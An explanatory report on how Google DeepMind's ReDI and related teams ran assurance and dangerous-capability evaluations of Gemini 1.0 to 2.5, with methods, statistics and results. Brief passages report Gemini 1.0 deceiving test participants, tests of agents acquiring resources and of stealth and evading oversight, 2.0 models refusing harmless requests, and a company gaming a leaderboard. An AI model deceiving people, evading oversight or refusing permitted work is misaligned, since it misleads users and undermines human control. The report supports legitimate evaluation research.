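# Google DeepMind's ReDI team and the assurance evaluations of Gemini 1.0 to 2.5

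## Who runs the evaluations and how separate they are from Gemini's developers

Assurance evaluations are safety tests that help Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, decide whether to release a new model. People outside the team that builds the model run the tests, using held-out prompts, which are test questions the builders have not seen. This report covers the tests of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. The group with the clearest public connection to the testing is Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team (ReDI).

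Developers also test their own models. Google DeepMind calls these tests development evaluations. Developers run them repeatedly during training to compare successive saved versions of the model and fix problems. The tests help improve a model but are a poor way to judge it. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's account of how it tested the first Gemini, points to two known problems. One is data contamination, where test prompts get into the training data and the model scores well because it was trained on the questions. The other is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it. If a team keeps picking whichever version scores best on a fixed set of harmful requests, the score on that set will go up even if the model handles other harmful requests as badly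 as before. Withholding test prompts from developers prevents them from tuning the model to those prompts, even by accident.

### The models and the documents about them

Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. The first Gemini 2.0 model followed in December 2024 and the first 2.5 model in March 2025. Each generation includes several models that differ in size and cost, such as Ultra, Pro and Flash.

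All of these models work with more than one modality, meaning a kind of input or output, such as text, image, audio or video. This complicates safety testing, because good behaviour in one modality does not guarantee it in another. For example, while training Gemini 1.0, Google DeepMind found that text-only safety examples did not work for harmful requests that combined text with an image, so it had to create separate examples for those.

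Outsiders know about the testing mostly from technical reports and model cards. Technical reports are long and cover a whole family of models. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 1.0, one for 1.5, and one for both 2.0 and 2.5. Model cards are short and cover a single model. According to *Imagen 3* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on an image generator, staff also write internal model cards. These record the most important performance and safety figures in a consistent format and inform what the company later tells the public.

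### The evidence for ReDI's role

In the Gemini 1.0 report, Google DeepMind names ReDI as the team that conducts model impact assessments, which are studies of the good and harm a model might do. It attributes assurance evaluations only to "a group outside of the model development team". In the 2.5 report, Google DeepMind again says that staff conduct these evaluations separately from the model development team, without saying which staff. Weidinger and colleagues attribute assurance evaluations to Google DeepMind's "safety and responsibility teams".

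Job advertisements fill much of this gap. In the summer of 2024 Google DeepMind advertised for a Head of Evaluations in ReDI, with applications due by 7 August. The successful candidate would lead a team of specialists and manage a roadmap of new tests across "internal assurance evaluations, external evaluations and policy-aligned evaluations for model teams". No other public document links ReDI to assurance evaluations so plainly. Google DeepMind's undated advertisement for a more junior job, *Data Scientist, Responsible Development and Innovation*, is consistent with this. The data scientist would help design safety evaluations, with a focus on sensitive content such as child safety. They would also curate the prompts with outside vendors and check how accurately human raters had scored the answers.

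Dawn Bloxwich, a co-author of the 2024 paper with Weidinger, also appears as a leader from Responsible Development and Innovation in the notes to a podcast episode, *How DeepMind redteams AI and why it matters*. In the episode, Bloxwich explains how the company combines structured evaluations with red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

The advertisement is good evidence that ReDI directed at least a large part of the assurance programme from mid-2024, which would include the testing of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. It is weaker evidence for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, which came out earlier. It still offers some support for those models, because Google DeepMind wanted the new head to expand an existing portfolio of evaluations.

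The evidence does not justify crediting ReDI with any particular Gemini result, because a job advertisement describes intended duties and is not a record of who ran which test. Other groups also contributed. The Head of Evaluations was to coordinate with separate teams working on autonomy and cybersecurity. For Gemini 1.0, child safety experts from Trust and Safety, a central Google team, helped write the adversarial prompts in their field and evaluate the answers. When Google DeepMind sought an engineering manager to run the team that builds and maintains assurance evaluations, with a deadline of 3 January 2025, it did not place the job in ReDI. ReDI may plausibly have decided what to test while engineers elsewhere built the evaluations, but Google DeepMind has not said how the work was divided.

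### From impact assessment to test topic

The impact assessment is the only work the Gemini 1.0 report attributes to ReDI by name, and it shapes later testing. For Gemini 1.0, the assessors considered text, image and video inputs and text output. They drew on published research, outside expertise and Google DeepMind's own ethics and safety work.

The assessors considered the model's potential benefits, such as captioning videos and describing images for people who cannot see them. They also considered the risks of sexually explicit, violent and hateful output, harm to children, and representational harm, which covers stereotyping and unequal treatment of groups. They asked whether someone could use its ability to understand images and video for surveillance, and considered the model's environmental and economic effects.

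Only some of these concerns can be tested on the model itself. Google DeepMind then designed evaluations for unsafe content, child safety and representational harm, where a rater can usually judge an individual response. For risks such as economic effects, which can't be judged from a single response, the company describes analysis but no test.

Google DeepMind wrote safety policies for Gemini that connect the assessment to the test. They cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment, dangerous content such as guidance on making weapons, and malicious content. Google DeepMind then used the policy definitions as the categories for measuring whether a model was ready to launch.

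According to Weidinger and colleagues, reviewers of early multimodal models saw that the company needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias when a model takes in one modality and produces another. Researchers responded by adopting published tests and writing their own. In one approach, they showed the model a picture of a person and asked something a picture usually cannot settle, such as the person's level of education. A model that answers anyway has made an ungrounded inference and may well have relied on a stereotype.

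Staff also drew test topics from incidents they monitored involving AI systems already in use, and from earlier releases, which had taught them that people would ask about medicine, employment and current affairs. The voluntary commitments on AI safety that Google made to the White House in 2023 influenced what its researchers looked at first.

ReDI assesses the model itself. For Gemini 1.0, a different group, the Google AI Principles team, assessed the products built on it, including Gemini Advanced, the chatbot that gave users access to the Ultra model. The two assessments can reasonably reach different conclusions because a product can have protections that the model lacks, such as filters that block unsafe answers.

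### The two councils and the neighbouring teams

ReDI's impact assessments go to the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), which also sees the assurance results before a release. Weidinger and colleagues describe it as a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts who review the company's work on ethical and safety grounds. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* listed its co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Besides Gemini, the council judges other research, projects and collaborations across the division against Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules for its work on AI.

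A second body, the AGI Safety Council, works alongside the RSC on extreme risks from future systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led this council. Both councils can request research as well as review it, so they have some influence over which tests exist.

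ReDI is easy to confuse with other Google DeepMind teams that work on safety. The AGI Safety and Alignment team studies how a model might fail to pursue the goals its designers intended, and builds tools to look inside models. According to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, the team also advises executives through the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for testing models for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* describes a team that works on catastrophic risks from current and future systems. ReDI's advertisements put more emphasis on content policy, child safety and fairness.

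The teams' work overlaps, though. In the podcast, Bloxwich, from ReDI's side of the company, discussed how the Frontier Safety Framework deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. ReDI also does more than testing. One of its governance directors, Sam Miller, leads an Emerging Impacts Team that tries to anticipate what future models will be able to do, according to Team4Tech's profile *Governance Director, Responsible Development and Innovation, Google DeepMind*. The 1.0 report's definition of assurance evaluations includes tests for dangerous capabilities as well as tests of content policy, so the term covers work by several of these teams, not just ReDI.

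### How far outside is "outside"?

Google DeepMind calls its assurance evaluations "arm's-length," which Weidinger and colleagues define as testing with prompts that the development team cannot access. Because this definition concerns only access to information, such testing would address concerns about contamination and Goodhart's law even if the testers worked alongside the developers.

The separation does much less to protect evaluators from pressure. During the launches of Gemini 1.0 to 2.5, ReDI and Gemini's developers belonged to the same division of a company with an interest in releasing the models, and the RSC that reviewed the results consisted of senior people from that division. "Outside of the model development team" therefore describes less independence than a casual reader might assume, though none of this shows that anyone softened a finding.

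ReDI also had some ties to the developers' own testing. The Head of Evaluations was to plan both the model teams' evaluations and the assurance tests, and to share the results of both with the people building new models. This has practical benefits, because testers who understand a model's development know where to look for failures, and developers can't fix failures they never hear about. But it also gives one manager an interest in helping the model pass as well as in finding out whether it should.

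For Gemini 1.0, Google DeepMind also invited independent organisations to design and run their own evaluations. Weidinger and colleagues see such external testers as a check on the internal work, able to confirm its results and spot what it has missed. These testers still depend on the company for computing resources, engineering help and early access to the model.

### The 2026 move to global affairs

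In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research organisation into Google DeepMind to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it explained in *Building for our AI future*. It had recently moved other responsibility teams the opposite way, into central Trust and Safety.

In August 2026, Google was reported to be moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September (DIGITIMES, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026). Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy. The original report was by Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, which had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to a summary in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

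Earlier in the month of the transfer, Demis Hassabis had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become chairman, and the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start a company (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the Gemini models remained in good hands with Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect.

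Staff objected to the transfer. They told managers that it would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building, Shopifreaks reported, and some asked to move to research groups. DIGITIMES described a related concern that the team would become less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. The campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech recorded similar fears about access and independence in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

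The staff concerns suggest why moving the testers out of the division that builds Gemini might not make them more independent. Independence depends on whom the testers answer to as well as on their distance from the developers, and a department that argues Google's case to governments has its own reasons to prefer favorable results. Distance also has a drawback if testers learn about a new model later, or learn less about it.

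None of these accounts mentions ReDI, so it is unclear whether the team was part of the transfer. Shopifreaks described a unit that tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Bloxwich covered both subjects on the podcast, so at least some of ReDI probably moved. The transfer came well over a year after the first Gemini 2.5 release, so it does not affect who tested the models from 1.0 to 2.5.

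## How an assurance evaluation is built, run and scored

In the Gemini 1.0 technical report, *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), Google sorts its safety testing into four kinds.

| Kind of testing | Who runs it | When | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development evaluation | The model's developers | Throughout training | The developers |
| Assurance evaluation | A group outside the development team | Usually at the end of a training run or another key milestone | Governance bodies such as the RSC; developers get only high-level findings |
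| External evaluation | Independent experts from outside Google | For Gemini 1.0, over a number of weeks, on a December 2023 version of Ultra | The internal team and governance groups, through periodic reports |
| Red teaming | Specialist internal teams | For Gemini 1.0, on a December 2023 version of Ultra | Staff who fix weaknesses and improve the evaluations |

Google (2025) explained in a report to the OECD that evaluations mostly cover known risks, while red teams also look for unknown ones. A red teamer can change tactics during a conversation and so find failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss. But the number of successful attacks depends on the attacker's skill, which makes it hard to compare models. When a red team finds a weakness, staff can turn it into a standing test.

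External testers of Gemini 1.0 chose their own methods and prompts. They mostly worked with safety filters on, because Google wanted them to see roughly what a user would see. Assurance evaluators test the model without those filters, so their results may differ from the external testers'.

Google ran its safety policy tests on every version of Gemini that it released in a product after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. It ran tests for dangerous capabilities only on certain versions with new or greater abilities.

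These labels have since changed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) does not list assurance evaluations by name, but it does list human red teaming by specialists outside the development team, who pass only high-level findings back to the developers. That sounds a lot like the earlier assurance evaluations.

### One image test from start to finish

To test whether Gemini 1.0 would give harmful answers about pictures, Google DeepMind had experienced content moderators find images and write adversarial questions, which try to draw out an answer that breaks the safety policy. A hypothetical example is a photo of cleaning products with a question about which ones to mix to make a poisonous gas. Google decided against generating adversarial images because they might not reflect the variety of pictures that users upload.

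Staff then split the prompts into a development set and a held-out assurance set.

If the same moderators supply the pool that is split into the development and assurance sets, both sets will probably reflect their habits, such as the kinds of image they think to look for. A model trained to handle the development set may then do well on the assurance set but fail when a user tries something the moderators never thought of.

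Evaluators give the model the assurance prompts, and human raters judge the answers. Because harmful images can be more upsetting than text, the raters get special training, a daily limit on their exposure and access to wellbeing support. According to Weidinger and colleagues, they can also opt out. An internal committee reviews these protections before the work begins.

The violation rate is the share of judged answers that break the policy. Evaluators report it to the people who review the release. Developers might hear that the model handles hateful images badly, but they do not see the prompts that exposed the problem.

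Even a summary like that reveals something about the test. Developers will respond, as intended, by collecting training examples of hateful images. But if evaluators use the same hidden set of prompts on version after version, developers can gradually adapt the model to it without seeing a prompt. Weidinger and colleagues write that the development team takes part in discussions before evaluators settle on a design, so developers may also know a good deal about how the test works.

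Raters sometimes judge something other than a policy violation. When Google tested for ungrounded inferences about people in images, raters recorded whether the model refused to answer and, if it did answer, whether it based its answer on something visible in the image. Some of the images contained the relevant information, such as a person doing a job that requires a particular qualification. These images help distinguish a careful model from one that refuses every question about a person.

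### Text, video and child safety prompts

Google's text prompts were in 12 languages and covered uses from generating code to editing text. Human testers collected and checked a small number of seed prompts for each category of harm. A language model generated many more from these seeds, and reviewers helped filter and rewrite them before staff split the set between development and assurance. This takes less work than writing a large set by hand, but the new prompts may closely resemble the seeds, so the set may test far fewer different things than it has prompts.

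Translating English prompts would not have been enough, because many harms take different forms across cultures. For example, hate speech in Japanese tends to target different groups than hate speech in American English.

Google's guidance for developers recommends including both explicit and implicit adversarial queries in a test set, because implicit ones are harder for models and safeguards to catch. An explicit query openly requests something harmful, such as bomb-making instructions. An implicit query may disguise the request with misspellings or a cover story, such as a cave researcher who needs a powerful explosive for an excavation.

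For video, Google worked with its Principles Pioneers, a group of more than 1,000 employees who represent 39 countries and regions and more than 85 languages. The Trust and Safety specialists who handled child safety worked across modalities, and their judgments contributed to a combined assessment of the risk.

People cannot rate everything at the speed developers need, so Google combined human ratings with automatic classifiers, which are programs trained on earlier model interactions to judge whether an answer breaks a policy. It still used human raters for the image-to-text tests. Some bias tests can be scored without raters or classifiers. BBQ, for instance, is a public set of multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. Its bias score runs from -1 for countering stereotypes to 1 for reinforcing them. Public bias tests quickly become less useful, however, because capable models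 soon reach very high scores. On most of those that Google used, accuracy soon came close to 99%.

Classifier errors matter most when violations are rare. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 answers break the policy. A classifier catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless answers, or 5%. The measured violation rate is therefore 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are harmless.

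Google DeepMind reviews flagged answers by hand to deal with this. For Gemini 3 Pro, reviewers found the apparent failures in automated development tests were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. But reviewing only flagged answers would not catch the two violations the classifier missed in the example. According to a later model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the company was still working to reduce both kinds of error.

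Human raters make mistakes too, and they can disagree about borderline answers. Google does not say in the Gemini 1.0 report how many people rated each answer or how it settled disagreements, so outsiders cannot estimate how much these problems affected the results.

### Why the prompts stay hidden

Assurance evaluations keep prompts from developers to guard against data contamination and Goodhart's law, which inflate scores in different ways.

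Even a little contamination can raise a score, as Google found with HellaSwag, a public test of everyday reasoning. A hundred extra training steps on web extracts matching the test's training set raised Gemini Ultra's accuracy to 96.0%, above the 92.3% that Google measured for OpenAI's GPT-4. HellaSwag measures ability, but contamination could raise a safety score in the same way.

Goodhart's law can distort a score even if no test prompt enters the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) identifies the company as Meta. Picking the best of 27 scores favours versions that were lucky or happened to suit that leaderboard.

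In an invented example, a model breaks the policy on 10% of both the developers' prompts and the held-out prompts. After further safety training, the rate falls to 2% on the developers' prompts but only to 6% on the held-out ones. The model has improved, but half of the apparent gain does not carry over to prompts the developers have not worked on. The 6% rate is the better estimate for unseen prompts, though it may still be too low if both sets came from one pool.

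Google DeepMind also updates its hidden sets, because prompts can leak into training data, policies change, and new modalities bring new risks. These updates make it harder to compare one generation of Gemini with another, since a lower violation rate on a new set could mean that the model is safer or that the prompts are easier. The fairest comparison would give both models the same prompts. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, because it has improved its automated tests.

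### How precise is a violation rate?

Suppose raters find 20 violations in 1,000 answers, a rate of 2%. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. The standard error, a measure of that variation, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. The Wilson method, which works well for rates near zero, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%.

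If each set in the invented example had 1,000 prompts, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 6%, because the 95% confidence interval around 6% runs from about 4.7% to 7.6%. Chance could easily explain a gap between 2% and 3%, because two equally safe models, each tested on its own 1,000 prompts, would differ by at least one percentage point about 15% of the time.

Results for a single type of harm can be much less certain. A model that breaks the policy on 5% of prompts would still have about an 8% chance of producing no violations in a set of 50. Finding no violations in a small set is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

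These calculations treat every prompt as an independent test. Prompts generated from the same seed probably aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is likely larger. Since most of the prompts are adversarial, a 2% violation rate does not mean that one ordinary request in 50 will produce a harmful answer. In some cases Google DeepMind instead measured unsafe behaviour under expected use, which is closer to the rate for ordinary requests.

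### Keeping prompts from Google itself

Google can hide prompts from Gemini's developers, but other people in the company still know them. This particularly concerns outside evaluators who want to reuse a private test. External testers of Gemini 1.0 worked through Google's cloud service or a chat interface, so their prompts passed through Google's systems. Google could promise not to record the prompts, but the testers would have had to trust that promise. Google could instead have given them the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, but that would have risked its intellectual property.

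*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot designed to avoid both problems, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

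The tests ran inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose hardware encrypts the data in memory so that the owner of the machine cannot read it. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave, and both ask it for a signed fingerprint of its software. They check that it is running what they expect.
2. Google uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, along with the code that each needs.
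3. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret sections, provided a program confirms that the hidden code uses only approved operations that cannot send data out.
4. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they agreed should have them.

OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software, reported in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its own test, then gave Google a confidential report. Neither published a safety score, so the pilot is evidence that the method can work but gives little evidence of how safe Flash-Lite is. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the work, though it does accept credits for using AI models from several companies,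 including Google DeepMind.

The pilot still required trust in Google. Engineers found it too difficult to run Flash-Lite using only open-source components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Google's services also signed and verified the software fingerprint, and outsiders could not independently reproduce each build of the enclave's operating system.

A more basic difficulty is that an enclave's protection assumes the cloud provider and the chip maker will not work together to break it. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. Even so, Google would probably have found it much harder to get the prompts from the enclave than from the records of an ordinary cloud service.

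Encryption added less than 5% in computing overhead, according to a published estimate that Trask and colleagues cite. Legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles. The pilot used a small model on a single graphics processor, and testing the largest models this way would require many linked enclaves.

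## What the evaluations found, from Gemini 1.0 to 2.5

Google reports that each generation of Gemini broke its content policies less often than the last, with some exceptions for questions about images. Google also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any capability level the company considers dangerous without extra safeguards, although the model triggered an early warning for its cyberattack capability.

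The evidence for the second finding is much more detailed. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the 2.0 and 2.5 models, has dozens of scores for dangerous capabilities. But it gives no violation rates or prompt counts for baseline assurance, its name for the assurance evaluations of content policies, unfair bias and risks specific to one modality. It describes those results in words such as "lower", which could mean a fall from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 1%.

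The record for earlier models has other gaps. In the 1.0 report, *Gemini*, Google presents development and assurance findings together, so readers can't tell which content and bias results came from held-out prompts. The Gemini 1.5 findings given here come from Google's later documents, not from the 1.5 technical report. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but none for 2.0 Pro.

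### Content policies

On text prompts, Google found that total violation rates fell during the work on Gemini 1.0, and that Ultra and Pro were about equally safe. Medical advice and harassment were the weakest areas.

Images caused more problems. In the first tests with adversarial images and questions, the models could produce captions that violated the policies. After further safety work, Google saw notable improvement in its latest Pro and Ultra models. On video, the models were weakest on hate speech and dangerous content. Some of those failures happened because the model made up details about the clip.

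For later generations, Google mostly compares one model or family with another. The table draws on the 2.5 report and four Google model cards: *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once.

| Model or family | Compared with | Assurance finding on content policies |
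|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.0 | Significant improvement |
| Gemini 2.0 family | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower violation rates in most modalities, slightly worse on image-to-text |
| Gemini 2.5 family | Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 families | Lower violation rates in most modalities |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Similar |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Similar or improved |
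| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Similar or improved |

Google adds that 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash had a relatively high violation rate on image-to-text, though overall rates remained low. The comparison is with other kinds of input, not with earlier models. Since the 2.0 family had already become slightly worse at handling images, it is unclear whether 2.5 handled them better or worse than 1.5 did.

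It is also unclear how much each model contributed to the 2.5 family's improvement. Flash was only "similar" to its predecessor, so Pro may account for most of the gain. Or Flash may have improved by an amount Google considered too small to mention.

The 2.5 report and the model cards give percentages for content safety, but these come from automated development evaluations and sometimes conflict with the assurance results. In Google's automated tests, 2.5 Flash's violation rate was 8.7 percentage points higher than 2.0 Flash's on text and 12.9 points higher on images. Staff who checked the flagged answers judged the overwhelming majority to be false alarms or not egregious.

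Different prompts and methods of judging could explain why the automated tests showed a decline and the assurance evaluations did not. The models' willingness to answer also matters, because a model that refuses every request never breaks a content policy. The 2.0 models refused many harmless requests, and Google gives "Do I sound Italian?" as an example of a question that 2.0 Flash might decline. In the automated tests, 2.5 Flash scored 33.5 points higher than 2.0 Flash at following instructions while remaining safe. If its violation rate on the assurance prompts was in fact similar, that would be an improvement, because the newer model was answering more requests.

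The 2.5 models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Violation rates for Pro and Flash tended to be slightly higher when these thinking traces were visible. This may only be because there was more text to judge, including harmful details that appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The difference matters most in products that show users the reasoning.

### Child safety

Google describes how specialists tested Gemini 1.0 for child safety but doesn't report what they found. It does report that the Gemini 2.5 models met or improved upon launch thresholds set by expert teams.

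This is the only area of baseline assurance where Google mentions passing thresholds. Meeting a threshold is more informative than a result reported only as "lower", because a model can improve on its predecessor and still be unsafe. But Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were or by how much the models passed.

Google appears to have prioritized child safety when it had to retest quickly. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the March 2025 release of 2.5 Pro had low violation rates across modalities and was safer than Gemini 1.5. For the May update, the card reports baseline results only for child safety, with similarly low violation rates.

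### Bias

On BBQ, the public multiple-choice test of stereotyping, Gemini 1.0's average bias score was close to zero. That is a good result, but a model that reinforces some stereotypes and counters others could also average near zero.

Google also checked whether Gemini 1.0 described images of people equally well across skin tones and gender appearances. It saw no large differences, but warned that the human captions it used as a standard could be biased. In a separate test using photographs from around the world, the models worked less well on images from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe.

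Gemini 1.0 could make ungrounded inferences about people in images and videos when a question prompted them. Some of its inferences about people in videos reinforced stereotypes. Google did not find that the models consistently made more ungrounded inferences about one group than another.

The 2.0 and 2.5 models made fewer ungrounded inferences than Gemini 1.5, but they were more likely to make them about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin. In an invented example, testers show a model photos of 100 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin and ask about each person's education, which the photos give no clue to. The model guesses for 12 people in the first group and six in the second, and declines to answer for the rest. Declining is the right response, so the model has treated the second group better on this test.

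The finding covers only how often the model guesses, not how insulting or harmful the guesses are, and six guesses that rely on ugly stereotypes could do more damage than 12 bland ones. It therefore doesn't show that the model is biased against people with lighter skin in general.

It also doesn't show that people with darker skin are better off overall. If the model is also more reluctant to answer reasonable questions about them, they get less useful help. Testing the model on images that do contain the answer, like those Google used for Gemini 1.0, could reveal this, but Google reports no such comparison by skin tone for 2.5.

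The disparity may not be new. Google did not see a consistent pattern in Gemini 1.0, but it may have missed a small difference, and it has since changed its test sets. Gemini 2.5 behaved much like 1.5 on Google's other bias evaluations.

### Dangerous capabilities and the alert thresholds

Google counted dangerous-capability tests as assurance evaluations for Gemini 1.0, but in the 2.5 report it lists them under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), separately from baseline assurance. Google doesn't credit ReDI with these tests in either report, though it says in the latter that Google DeepMind's Cyber team ran its own cybersecurity tests.

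Google tested Gemini 1.0 before the FSF existed, so it had no formal levels to compare the results with. In one-to-one conversations, the models sometimes deceived or influenced human participants, but the results were mixed overall. Google also tested whether software agents built on the models could acquire resources and improve themselves. The agents were not close to succeeding on most of these tasks.

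Google DeepMind published the FSF in May 2024 and updated it in February 2025. The framework defines critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. The table lists the CCLs Google used for Gemini 2.5. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| CCL | What a model at this level could do | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
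|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN Uplift 1 | Substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties | Not reached | Undecided; alert threshold reached |
| Cyber Autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cyber Uplift 1 | Cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact cyberattacks at least tenfold | Not reached; alert threshold reached | Not reached; alert threshold reached |
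| Machine Learning R&D Autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost | Not reached | Not reached |
| Machine Learning R&D Uplift 1 | Substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Probably not reached | Probably not reached |
| Instrumental Reasoning 1 and 2 | Understand its situation and evade oversight well enough that it might undermine human control; at level 2, even when people monitor its written reasoning | Not reached | Not reached |

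Google sets an alert threshold well below each CCL. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a CCL corresponds to a score of 80 and that models gain at most 20 points between rounds of testing. With an alert threshold of 60, a model that scored below the threshold in one round could not exceed the CCL before the next. This works only if progress is fairly steady, so Google also runs tests when it sees or expects an unusual jump in ability.

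Google relied on 2.5 Pro's results for 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite. It reasoned that both models were less capable than Pro and so were unlikely to reach a CCL that Pro had not reached.

To assess deceptive alignment, the risk that a model pursues hidden goals, the evaluations tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's stealth and awareness of its own situation. The model passed fewer than half of these tests.

### Cyberattacks

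Most of the cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find hidden information. Gemini 1.0 Ultra could solve various entry-level challenges but struggled when it had to explore and plan over many steps. It was also poor at spotting security flaws in source code.

For Gemini 2.5, Google used two sets of challenges. The autonomous offence suite tests whether a model can carry out attacks alone. The key skills benchmark covers four skills an attacker needs: gathering information, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. Easy challenges are at the level of a college student, and hard ones are at the level of an experienced professional.

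| Model | Offence suite: easy | Medium | Hard | Key skills: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, March version | 75/76 | 10/13 | 1/13 | 6/8 | 11/28 | 4/12 |
| 2.5 Pro, June report | 74/76 | 11/13 | 1/13 | 7/8 | 14/28 | 6/12 |
| 2.5 Deep Think | 73/76 | 13/13 | 3/13 | 6/8 | 17/28 | 4/12 |

The offence suite showed little about progress from 2.0 to 2.5, because the easy and medium challenges had become too easy and the hard ones were still too hard. The key skills benchmark showed clear gains at every level. Deep Think scored lower than 2.5 Pro on the benchmark's hard challenges, but Google had made some challenges more difficult in the meantime, and Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro on the revised set.

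A model gets credit for a challenge if any one of its attempts succeeds, which makes sense for estimating danger because a real attacker can often try again. But on the key skills benchmark, Google gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts per challenge and the earlier models only 10 to 30, which could exaggerate the improvement. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a challenge about 40% of the time with 10 attempts and about 92% with 50. Google also left out five challenges for 2.0 Pro.

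The software around the model affects the score too. Google later got much better cyber results from Gemini 1.5 Pro than it had first published, and thought this was probably due to further training and better software for running the model as an agent. A model may therefore be able to do more than testers could get it to do at the time.

By May 2025, Google had reported that the March version of 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1. Google reran some of the cyber tests on the May version, which did not reach the CCL. In its June report, Google said that a revision in the next few months might reach the CCL. Deep Think, released in August, did not reach it. Two later models, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to an extract from Google's 3.1 Pro card published by ConductAtlas.

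Google does not publish the score that triggers the alert, so outsiders cannot check how close any of these models came to it. For Deep Think, cybersecurity experts judged whether the model had reached the CCL, using its scores and records of individual attempts.

### Automating AI research

To test whether Gemini could speed up AI development, Google used RE-Bench, a public set of seven machine learning tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. In one, the model must make a training program run faster without changing what it produces. Google left out two tasks because they required internet access.

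Each score compares the model's solution with a weak starting solution and a good reference solution written by a person:

normalised score = (model's score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

If the starting solution scores 20 and the reference solution 60, a model that scores 50 gets 0.75. The model had 32 hours for each task, as either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours.

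Google reports that 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, and beat them on two tasks. In one task, 2.5 Pro had to build a language model without basic operations such as division, which rules out the usual designs. It succeeded by borrowing from a less common design in the research literature.

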